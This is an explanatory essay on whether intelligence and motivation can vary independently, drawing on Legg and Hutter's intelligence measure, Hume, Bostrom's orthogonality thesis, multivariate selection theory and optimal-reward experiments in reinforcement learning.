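# Can intelligence and motivation be treated as separate variables?

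## What it means for intelligence and motivation to be separate

People commonly explain the behavior of an animal, a person or a machine by its intelligence and motivation. Intelligence is how well the agent gets what it wants, and motivation is what it wants and how strongly. Treating them as separate variables means that each has its own value, like a ship's speed and heading, and that we can ask what happens if intelligence changes while motivation stays the same.

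People usually raise the question in everyday terms, such as whether a cleverer dog would be easier to live with or just better at opening the fridge, or whether a person who woke up much brighter tomorrow would still want the same job. They also ask it about machines. *The Selfish Machine* reports an argument by optimists about artificial intelligence that machines that surpass humans need not develop a human-like drive for dominance, since natural selection did not produce them. People who ask such questions assume that everything else could stay the same while intelligence increases. Whether it could depends a good deal on what "intelligence" and "motivation" mean.

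### Definitions of intelligence that already contain a goal

Intelligence is how well an agent finds means to its ends across a range of environments. An environment is everything outside the agent that determines the results of its actions, such as the food supply, the weather or the rules of a game. Motivation determines what an agent pursues and how hard. It includes drives and goals. Drives are built-in tendencies, such as hunger, fear or curiosity, that prompt behaviour without any reasoning. Goals can be final, meaning the agent wants them for their own sake, or instrumental, meaning it wants them because they help it reach something else, as most people want money.

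In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew a similar definition of intelligence from a collection of older ones by psychologists. For them, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their view, an agent with no objective, or with no desire to use its mind on the world, might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. So an agent must have a goal before its intelligence can be measured.

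Their mathematical version shows where the goal goes. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense its goal therefore never changes. In a broader sense the environment sets the goal, because the environment determines which actions earn reward, much as a trainer gets a dog to do tricks by handing out treats for them. The intelligence of an agent π is then

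Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight that the environment gets in the total. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one environment and badly nearly everywhere else, and so it comes out with a very low score. Nobody can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge; one can only approximate it.

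This formula has no term for motivation. It assumes that the agent fully wants reward, so an agent that wants something else, or wants reward only mildly, gets a lower score, just as if it were less able. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random above only those that actively try to perform badly. Yet an agent that avoided every reward in every environment might need a lot of skill to do it, and it would still score below the random agent. This isn't a serious flaw in a measure of performance, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to increase intelligence without changing motivation, because a low score could come from a lack of either.

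The list of environments and the weight given to each are also choices. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify giving simple environments more weight. With other weights, some agents would rank differently. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) goes further, arguing that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that mixes description with evaluation, and that every definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, machine intelligence that rivals the human kind) rests on assumptions about which goals are worth reaching. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which gives other work less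 weight. The argument seems right, but it concerns the values of whoever writes the definition, and gives no reason yet to think that a smarter agent would want different things.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. Such reasoning needs a goal, but any goal will do. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and contrast it with general human intelligence, which on their account includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. If intelligence is instrumental, its separation from motivation follows almost directly from the definition, which excludes questions about what to want. The separation needs an argument if intelligence includes reflection on goals, because an agent's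 intelligence then partly determines its motives.

The idea that thinking and wanting are different in kind predates computers. David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason works out how ideas relate and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debt. That desire comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and the arithmetic only directs it. Since reason cannot motivate action, Hume thought, it cannot oppose a passion either, and he called it "the slave of the passions". On his view it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He did allow beliefs to change some desires: a man who craves a fruit for its taste stops craving it once he learns that it tastes bad.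 In modern terms, his view is that reasoning can revise instrumental goals and correct mistakes about objects, but cannot change final goals. He thought people tend to believe otherwise because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Philosophers still argue about what he meant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes, and about whether he was right. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of a person who judges that an antibiotic would cure an infection but feels no pull to take it. However, according to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, some philosophers hold that certain beliefs, especially moral ones, do motivate by themselves.

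### Five claims that "separate" can make

Suppose Hume was right. It still would not follow that clever agents and dull ones want the same things on average, or that anyone could make an agent cleverer without altering what it wants. "Separate" can stand for at least five different claims:

1. Free combination: any level of intelligence could go together with any motivation.
2. No correlation: in some particular population, the more intelligent agents do not tend to have different motives from the less intelligent ones.
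3. Separate change: something can alter one of the two and leave the other as it was.
4. Constant effect: a given rise in intelligence makes the same difference to results whatever the agent's motivation, and the other way round.
5. Identifiability: an observer with enough data on behaviour could work out the agent's intelligence and its motivation separately.

Bostrom asserts free combination, with some hedges, and calls it the orthogonality thesis. He allows that a very simple mind might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and he says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible but still hard to build. Free combination is a claim about what could exist, and it can hold even when any of the other four fails.

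Two traits can be correlated and still be separate. In a group of 100 dogs, 40 might be both clever and eager, 40 neither, 10 only clever and 10 only eager. All four combinations exist, but 80% of the clever dogs are eager, compared with 20% of the others, which gives a correlation of 0.6. That correlation describes this group and doesn't mean the traits must go together. A kennel owner who picked ten dogs of each kind would have a group with no correlation.

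Changing one variable separately from another requires what philosophers and statisticians call an intervention, a change to one variable that affects the others only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses versions of the idea by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. Real changes often affect other variables directly. Suppose an owner gives a dog a richer diet to make it better at finding hidden food, and the dog then concentrates better but is also less hungry. If it finds less food than before, this doesn't show that concentration is bad for searching, because the loss of hunger is a confound that could explain the result just as well. Practice at the task, with the diet unchanged, might come closer to an intervention. A claim that intelligence and motivation can change separately must therefore specify the method, since it can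 be true of training and false of diet in the same animal.

Some combinations of intelligence and motivation are also unstable. Bostrom mentions an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for very long. Such a mind could exist briefly, but its motivation acts on its intelligence, so giving it that desire would soon change both.

### A forager with two settings

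A numerical example helps explain constant effect and identifiability. Suppose a bird digs for grubs. Its ability is the share of tries that succeed, either 30% or 60%, and its drive is the number of tries it makes in a day, either 5 or 10. Multiplying the two gives the average number of grubs it finds in a day: 1.5 if both are low, 3 if only drive is high, 3 if only ability is high, and 6 if both are high.

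Free combination holds here, since all four birds are possible. Separate change also holds, because one setting can change without the other. Constant effect fails when we count grubs, because doubling ability adds 1.5 for the lazy bird and 3 for the keen one, so the amount ability adds depends on how hard the bird is trying. It holds if we measure ratios instead, since doubling ability doubles both birds' catch. But the number of grubs matters to the bird, because if it needs five a day to raise its young, the extra ability gives only the keen bird enough.

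The two birds in the middle show a problem with identifiability. Both average 3 grubs a day, so an observer who knows only the averages cannot tell which bird is able and which is keen, however many days the averages cover. Daily totals help, because the bird with ten tries will bring home more than five grubs on about one day in twenty, which the bird with five tries can never do. Counting the tries distinguishes them even faster.

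The number of tries is behaviour, though, and may not measure the motive behind it. Suppose each bird digs until it has three grubs. At a success rate of 30% that takes ten tries on average, and at 60% it takes five. These averages match those of the two middle birds, but now the birds have the same appetite and differ only in ability. An observer who used tries to measure keenness would wrongly conclude that the abler bird was less keen. One way to tell whether a bird has a fixed habit or a target catch is to make the grubs easier to reach. A bird with a fixed habit of ten tries would still make ten, while a bird that wants three grubs would stop sooner.

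That test changes the environment, which is a third variable. The figures so far assumed ordinary ground. The table below adds two other kinds of ground for the same four birds, each still making its fixed number of tries. One holds only three grubs a day, and each bird's chance of success per try stays the same until the last grub is gone. The other is so rich that every try succeeds.

| Success rate on ordinary ground | Tries a day | Ordinary ground | Three grubs a day at most | Every try succeeds |
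|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2.59 | 5 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 2.44 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.99 | 10 |

Extra ability helps the keen bird more on ordinary ground, but it helps the lazy bird more where there are only three grubs to find. There, doubling ability adds about 1.12 grubs for the lazy bird and only 0.55 for the keen one, which was already finding most of them. In the richest ground, ability makes no difference, and the number of grubs found depends only on the number of tries.

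Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case of the same thing, a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing scores as well as a highly intelligent one. They also describe a case in which intelligence does harm. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have long since noticed the pattern and will say yes again, but this time the questioner shoots him. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Their measure averages over a very large set of environments because success in any single one can come from luck or from an environment that happens to suit the agent.

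The environment can also affect motivation. Suppose a drought drives the grubs deeper and halves the least able bird's success rate, from 30% to 15%, without changing its skill. If hunger then makes the bird try ten times a day instead of five, it still catches 1.5 grubs a day on average, and an observer who recorded only the average catch would see no change.

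## Why natural selection does not change intelligence alone

An owner who wants a cleverer dog can try to train it without changing its appetite. Evolution offers no obvious equivalent. From fairly ordinary evolutionary genetics, one can build an argument that natural selection never raises intelligence and leaves everything else as it was:

1. Selection acts on whole organisms, through what they do: how they feed, flee, mate and raise their young.
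2. What an organism does depends jointly on its abilities, its drives, its body and its surroundings.
3. Inherited differences often affect several of these at once.
4. A new ability changes how the organism lives, and so changes which drives selection favours afterwards.

If natural selection does not change intelligence alone, then whenever a lineage (a population and its descendants) became more intelligent, its drives changed too, so we cannot observe the effects of intelligence by itself in any lineage.

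The argument has no standard source, although its parts are mostly textbook biology. *On the absurdity of g* (2016), a blog post about plans to engineer cleverer people, makes a similar argument. It says that no one could make people smarter by turning up a single dial, because the brain has hundreds of dials that work together. The post also calls general intelligence a myth, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that a single factor typically explains around 40% of the variation in human test performance, and that factor could itself depend on hundreds of dials. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also starts from selection but concludes that competition among self-improving agents favours goals whose pursuit depends on intelligence. That could be true even if intelligence sometimes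 changed alone.

### Selection acts on combinations

When a hawk catches a mouse, it removes the mouse's memory, boldness and short legs from the population together. Svensson, Marques and colleagues (2021) point out that ecologists and evolutionary biologists have long known that selection acts on combinations of traits. They think genomic research has often neglected this theory.

*The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, from the open online textbook LibreTexts, describes an example in garter snakes. In a 1992 study, Edmund Brodie released hundreds of lab-born snakes into the wild and recaptured the survivors. He had first measured how striped each snake was and how often it reversed direction when fleeing a simulated predator. Neither trait alone had a detectable effect on survival, but the combination did. The snakes with the best chances were either very striped and seldom reversed,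 or had little striping and reversed often. Whether reversing helps a snake therefore depends on how striped it is.

Ability and motivation can combine in the same way. In a discussion published in *The Nature of Intelligence* (Bock, Goode and Webb, 2000), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalled a news report that the police in New London, Connecticut, had rejected an applicant because his IQ was 125. They preferred scores between 95 and 115. Another psychologist, Nathan Brody, replied that high scorers did the job well enough but tended not to stay in it. The police were selecting people for what they would do over a whole career, which depended on their motivation as well as their ability.

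### The breeder's equation

To predict how much a drive will change when selection favours an ability, we can start with the breeders' rule for a single trait, which Svensson (2023) gives as R = h²S. R is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that offspring inherit in a predictable way. S is the difference between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole population. If the parents average two points above the population and the heritability is 0.5, their offspring will average one point above it.

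Russell Lande extended the rule to many traits in 1979, in a paper that applied it to brain size and body size. He and Stevan Arnold then showed how to measure selection on traits that vary together; this was Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Field biologists had until then usually estimated selection one trait at a time. The general equation is R = Gβ. For an ability (trait 1) and a drive (trait 2), it becomes

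R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

R₂ = G₂₂β₂ + G₁₂β₁

R₁ and R₂ are the changes in average ability and average drive from one generation to the next. β₁, the selection gradient on ability, is how much an animal's relative fitness (its expected number of offspring divided by the population average) rises with each extra unit of ability while the drive stays the same. β₂ is the corresponding gradient for the drive. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the additive genetic variances of ability and the drive. They measure how much animals differ in each trait because of gene effects that add up and so pass reliably to offspring. G₁₂ is the additive genetic covariance between the two traits. It is positive if the inherited differences that raise ability tend to raise the drive too, and negative if they tend to lower it. G is the table of these variances and covariances.

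Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.4, so the genetic correlation is also 0.4. If selection favours ability with a gradient of 0.5 and does not act directly on the drive (β₂ = 0), ability rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in a generation. The drive also rises, by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, even though it made no difference to any animal's success.

To keep the drive where it was, selection must push against it with a gradient of −0.2, because −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0. But the covariance works in both directions, so pushing the drive down also pulls ability down, by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Ability now gains only 0.42. The same total gain in ability takes about 19% more generations. Other correlations give these results:

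| Genetic correlation | Change in drive if selection ignores it | Selection needed to hold the drive still | Gain in ability with the drive held still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.495 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the drive hardly changes, and holding it constant barely slows progress in ability. Holding it constant stops that progress completely only if the correlation is 1.

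The 0.4 is invented, and good figures for intelligence and drives are scarce. In one study that Burkart and colleagues review, 43 mice took six learning tests, and those that did well across the tests also tended to explore more. This correlation was between traits measured in the animals, so it combines genetic and environmental parts (Cheverud 1988). A mouse might be both quick and curious because of how it grew up, in which case G₁₂ could be zero. In later experiments, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their test results, so exploring more probably did not cause the better learning.

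### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A trait can change without selection in its favour, as bill length did in one species of Darwin's finches. LibreTexts reports that of 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. The survivors were heavier than average and had longer, deeper bills. When researchers allowed for the correlations between these traits, they found positive selection gradients for weight (0.477) and bill depth (0.528), but a weak negative one for bill length (−0.144). Among birds of equal weight and bill depth, a longer bill brought no advantage and may have done slight harm. Average bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because bill length had strong genetic correlations with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.9).

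In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*. He described a toy containing balls of several sizes and layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. There is selection *of* green balls, since they get through, but selection *for* small size, since size is the cause. Among the finches, there was selection of longer bills, but selection for deeper bills and greater weight.

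Sober's distinction also implies that selection can act on whole organisms and still be selection for only one of their traits. The toy sorts whole balls, colour included, but only size affects the sorting. Similarly, a lineage could have been selected for intelligence, with its drives changing only as a side effect. Equally, animals could have survived because they were persistent, with cleverness increasing as a side effect. Someone who knew only that both traits had increased couldn't tell which had happened.

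Measuring the change more carefully would not show which traits selection acted on. Schluter and Smith (1986) note that one can infer the forces of selection from the response only if one knows the genetic parameters. For most extinct populations, nobody will ever know one of these parameters, the genetic correlation between the traits. In the example above, ability rose by 0.5 and the drive by 0.2. If the correlation was 0.4, selection acted on ability alone. If it was zero, selection also favoured the drive, with a gradient of 0.2. If it was 0.8, selection acted against the drive, with a gradient of about −0.56, and favoured ability much more strongly, at about 0.94.

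Even in living animals, a selection gradient identifies the cause of survival only if researchers have measured everything relevant. A well-fed chick may grow up quicker to learn and more likely to breed. If nobody recorded its food, researchers will attribute to learning an advantage that came from the food. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) discuss a method that avoids this bias by relating fitness directly to the genetic part of each trait. Researchers can use it to predict how the population will change, but not to distinguish direct selection on a trait from indirect selection. Making that distinction was the great strength of Lande and Arnold's approach.

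### Why the same inheritance affects several traits

One cause of genetic covariance is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. At the symposium that led to the volume by Bock and colleagues, the geneticist David Houle illustrated this with an imaginary creature that feeds only as a larva and breeds as an adult. Some of its genes influence how much food it gathers. A better version of such a gene improves both survival and fertility, because the creature has more resources for each. Other genes influence how it divides those resources, so that more armour means fewer eggs. These genes produce a negative correlation between survival and fertility. A third group affects only one of the two.

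Houle suspected that much of the variation in mental ability might come from genes like those for gathering food. A brain uses a lot of energy and depends on the rest of the body, and he predicted that some genes "for" intelligence would turn out to regulate things such as blood sugar. If he was right, these genes should also affect drives, since an animal short of energy probably explores less and gives up sooner. He had evidence from fruit flies that such shared effects are common. In flies that had accumulated mutations for 44 generations without natural selection, every correlation between the measured components of fitness, such as lifespan and fertility at different ages, was positive, and none differed significantly from 1. This suggests that a typical new mutation damaged all these components at once.

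Covariance can also come from linkage. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a variant that speeds up learning may be passed on with a neighbouring variant that increases boldness for many generations. Paired chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form, which eventually separates the two variants, sooner if they lie further apart.

Mate choice can create associations between genes that aren't neighbours. LibreTexts gives the example of females that differ in how strongly they prefer long tails. Those with the strongest preference tend to mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring inherit genes for both traits. If longer tails then help males for some other reason, the preference spreads too, even though it has no direct effect on the success of the females that hold it. In the equation, the change in preference is the covariance times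 the selection gradient on tails. A preference is a motive, so here selection on a body part changes what animals want. If the preferred trait were a visible sign of intelligence instead, selection for that sign would strengthen the preference for it.

The brain's need for energy ties ability to the rest of the animal in a more basic way. According to Burkart and colleagues, general cognitive processes may require a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. An animal whose brain uses more energy has to eat more or save energy elsewhere, and either is likely to affect its appetite or its activity. It may also have less energy for reproduction. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) discusses the "grey-ceiling" hypothesis, which links larger brains to slower maximum population growth and therefore a higher risk of extinction.

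### When a new ability changes the niche

Everything described so far could happen in a fixed environment, but animals also change the environments in which selection acts on them. Biologists call this niche construction. A beaver's dam makes a pond, and beavers then evolve as animals that live in ponds.

The foraging birds from the earlier example show how this might affect a drive. The abler birds succeed in 60% of their tries, so on ordinary ground one that makes ten tries a day instead of five finds three more grubs. Suppose each try uses a fifth of the energy in a grub. The five extra tries then use the energy of one grub and bring in three, so selection favours the keener bird. If these skilful birds thin out the grubs until only three a day remain for each of them, the first five tries already find most of the three. The five extra tries add only 0.4 of a grub but still use the energy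 of one, so selection starts to favour the lazier bird. If their skill instead let them move onto ground where every try succeeds, the extra tries would bring in five grubs, and selection would favour keenness more strongly than on ordinary ground. The birds' ability is the same in each case, but how they use it changes the selection on their drive.

Human intelligence may now be changing how selection acts on human motives. In the volume by Bock and colleagues, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that contraception has changed which motives lead to children. Before contraception, people who wanted sex and status generally had children whether or not they wanted them. Now a wish for children matters far more. Nesse cites a study of women in their twenties by Linda Mealey and Nancy Segal, which estimated the heritability of this wish at 0.3 to 0.35, and he concludes that selection should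 now favour it strongly. He didn't want to rest much on one simple finding, but the example is a good illustration of how a product of intelligence can alter selection on a desire without a gene that affects both.

### Whether "never" is too strong

The conclusion that intelligence never changes alone is much stronger than the premise that inherited differences often affect several traits. It helps to separate three claims: that natural selection never has changed intelligence alone, that it never could, and that nobody could learn from any lineage what intelligence does by itself.

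Taken literally, the historical claim is almost certainly true, because gene frequencies shift by chance in every finite population, so no lineage has ever changed in one respect and stayed exactly the same in all others. But this is trivial, since it holds for every trait. Biologists can still find out how longer legs affect running, even though no lineage grew longer legs without changing in other ways. For the claim to matter, the drives must have changed enough to affect behaviour. Whether they did depends on the correlations and the selection in each lineage, which can't be worked out from general principles.

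In the two-trait model, selection can change intelligence alone unless the genetic correlation is perfect. Breeders can apply the necessary counter-selection, and it can also arise in nature. But real animals have many drives, and keeping all of them unchanged is much harder than keeping one unchanged. Suppose there are ten drives that are genetically uncorrelated with each other, each with a genetic correlation of 0.3 with ability. Holding any one of them constant would cut the gain in ability from 0.5 to 0.455. Holding all ten constant takes a selection gradient of −0.15 on each, which reduces the gain by 0.045 per drive and leaves only 0.05, a tenth of the original. With enough such drives, no inherited variation in ability would be left that didn't also affect some drive, even though no single correlation was close to 1.

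The correlations also change. The breeder's equation predicts a few generations well, but Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, warns that the initial variances have essentially no predictive power in the long run, once gene frequencies have shifted substantially. Houle gives an example from fruit flies. New mutations that reduce survival from egg to adult also slow development, with a correlation near 1, yet in a natural population the correlation between the two traits is close to zero. He takes this to fit the idea that selection removes many of the mutations that harm both traits, so that more of the remaining variation affects only one trait or improves one at the expense of the other. Selection can also strengthen a correlation when it favours particular combinations of traits, as in the garter snakes.

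A narrow ability can probably change more independently than a general one. Burkart and colleagues mention that selection may give a species an excellent spatial memory for finding stored food without making it any better at other problems. Such specialised mechanisms, often called modules, are supposed to be easy to change without affecting the rest of the animal, although researchers dispute whether they evolve more easily. But a better memory for stored food is too narrow a gain to count as a rise in intelligence, and more broadly useful abilities affect more of the animal's life.

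A change in intelligence alone would be the clearest evidence of its effects, but comparing many lineages could also help. If boldness rose with intelligence in some lineages and fell as intelligence rose in others, the comparison could partly separate their effects, given good measures of both traits and of whatever else differed. This is how people study most things they can't experiment on. So the argument gives a strong reason to distrust conclusions from one lineage, but a much weaker reason to think we can learn nothing about intelligence from evolution.

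Natural selection can also hold a drive almost still. Suppose the drive was already at its best value before selection began to favour ability, and that animals do worse the further they depart from that value. As the covariance pulls the drive upwards, selection begins to pull it back. Suppose this opposing pull grows by 0.5 for every unit the drive moves from its best value. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.4, the drive will settle 0.4 units above the best value, where the opposing pull reaches the required −0.2. From then on, ability rises by 0.42 units a generation while the drive stays put. Over ten such generations ability gains 4.2 units, whereas without the opposing pull the drive would also have gained two.

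Natural selection can change intelligence without changing a drive only while the best level of that drive stays the same. If greater intelligence makes a different level of hunger, fear or curiosity more useful, selection will move the drive to that level, even when the genetic correlation between intelligence and the drive is zero.

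## Why the best motives depend on an agent's abilities

Greater intelligence can change how strong a drive should be, because many drives do a job that reasoning could also do. A squirrel that hides nuts in autumn is more likely to live until spring and breed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the squirrel doesn't know this and hides nuts because it wants to. A squirrel could in principle care only about passing on its genes, and store nuts as part of a plan for doing so. But it would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could have had one.

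In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that evolution built brains whose rewards come soon after an action and tend, over a much longer time, to correlate with having more descendants. For example, eating sugary fruit in autumn lets an animal store fat, which helps it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Animals can't foresee all that, but an apple tastes good at once, so the animal only has to learn how to get more apples.

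Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cared only about reproducing would still eat, as long as it knew that starving animals have no young. He is replying to the objection that such an agent would starve because it had no separate drive to eat. The same applies to curiosity, because an agent that knows it tends to be useful to look into things for no particular reason will do so without needing to enjoy it. So a drive adds nothing for an agent that already knows what the drive is good for and can act on that knowledge.

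Humans can plan, yet they still have the drives. Yudkowsky's main explanation is that evolution cannot redesign a working brain from scratch, but he adds that early brains could use only short-term desires. If evolution's inability to redesign were the whole explanation, an engineer building an agent from scratch would leave the drives out. But if limited foresight is also a reason to have them, the engineer would include them in any agent that couldn't see far enough ahead. Computer experiments can test this because the engineer does build those agents from scratch.

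### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect more reward, a number like the one in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Programmers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want done. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for rewards that would lead the agent to do more of what its programmers want.

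Their method separates two things that programmers usually treat as one. F is the measure of success, which stands for reproductive success in an animal or for the designer's aims in a machine. The internal reward, r, is what the agent itself learns from and tries to collect, so it plays the part of the agent's motivation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best internal reward for an agent A in a way that comes to this:

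best(A) = arg max over r in R(A) of E[F(h)]

R(A) is the set of internal rewards that the agent could have. To score one of them, we put the agent in an environment drawn at random from some range, run it for its lifetime with that reward, and record everything that happens as its history, h. F(h) measures how successful the agent was, and E[F(h)] is the average over many such runs. The best reward is the one with the highest average. Researchers call the problem of finding it the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 dissertation.

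R(A) always includes a reward that copies F exactly, so the best reward can never do worse than the copy. It can do better because the search doesn't change the agent's learning method, memory or planning, and these may not be good enough to turn the copy into successful behaviour. A different reward may be best for a different agent. This link between abilities and motives doesn't depend on shared genes.

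Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar view of human preferences. In their analysis, an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about how many descendants it has. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values things like eating and sex.

### Thirst and an interest in boxes

Singh and colleagues searched for the best rewards in two simulated worlds, each a grid of 36 squares with some internal walls. One world had food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point of success each time it ate and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

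The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made water so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

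The other world had two closed boxes with food inside. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and they ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

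These drives made up for slow learning and short lives. Singh and colleagues note that a simple reward for eating would have been enough if the agents had had enough time in an unchanging world and a learning method guaranteed to reach the best behaviour.

Some of the differences between rewards came from the learning method. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Yet agents did much better when hunger gave a slightly negative reward than when it gave zero, apparently because the negative values made untried actions look attractive, which encouraged exploration. So two rewards that favour the same behaviour in theory can lead a real learner to behave differently.

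### When planning improves

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied an agent's ability directly. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all actions look equally good to the bird, so it moves at random.

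The alternative reward combined eating with a simple form of curiosity, a bonus for doing something the bird had not done lately in that place. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best mixture and compared it over 200,000 steps with a reward based only on eating.

At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random whatever it wants. At depths between 0 and 8, curiosity helped greatly. In some cases a bird with the best mixture of curiosity and hunger for worms did at least as well as one that planned two steps further and cared only about worms. From depth 8 the bird could always foresee its next meal, and no other reward could improve on one for eating alone.

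Planning is only one ability, though. In another experiment the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it, and it did not keep track of where it had already looked. With a reward for eating alone it got stuck and ate less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, reward for eating alone | less than 0.01 |
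| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Unlimited planning, best mixture of eating and curiosity | 74.5 |
| Unlimited planning that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

In the best mixture of motives, curiosity had nearly seven times the weight of eating. Here curiosity made up for the agent's poor memory, which no amount of planning could do.

Sorg and colleagues also built a world with a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept going in and out on the same side and ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward also penalised places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so it went the long way round and ate 89.5. The same reward scored 78.2 in a world where a fan blew the agent off course, close to the 80.6 scored by the best reward found in that world. It worked well in both worlds because in each there was one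 part of its surroundings that the agent couldn't model.

But the best motive doesn't always change with ability. In the last experiment, an agent learned to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. The researchers varied how finely the agent could distinguish the arm's positions and speeds. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the coarsest, and the best reward they found was about the same throughout.

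### An animal that opens boxes

The same drive can help a short-sighted animal and hinder a far-sighted one. For example, suppose an animal comes across ten boxes a day, hours apart. Six contain a meal and four are empty, and a mark on the lid shows which are full. Opening a box takes one step and uses a fifth of a meal's worth of energy. Eating takes another step and provides one meal's worth. Walking past uses no energy. The animal chooses the option it expects to give the highest total reward over the steps it can foresee.

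If the animal plans one step ahead and values only food and energy, it never opens a box. Opening yields −0.2 and walking past yields 0, because the meal comes after the one step it considers. It will open a box only if opening earns an extra reward of more than 0.2. With an extra 0.3, opening yields 0.1, so the animal opens the box and then eats whatever is inside. If it gets the extra reward for opening any box, whatever the mark on the lid, it opens the empty ones too.

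An animal that plans five steps ahead doesn't need this extra reward. Opening a full box yields −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and opening an empty one yields −0.2, so the animal opens only full boxes. If it has the extra reward anyway, opening an empty box yields 0.1, so it opens empty boxes too.

| Steps planned ahead | Extra reward for opening | Boxes opened | Meals eaten | Meals minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
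| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | none | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

In a program, planning depth and the extra reward would be two separate settings. Any depth could be combined with any reward, and either could be changed without changing the other. But a programmer who wanted the animal to do well would need to know one setting to choose the other, because the short-sighted animal needs an extra reward above 0.2 and the far-sighted one does best with less than 0.2.

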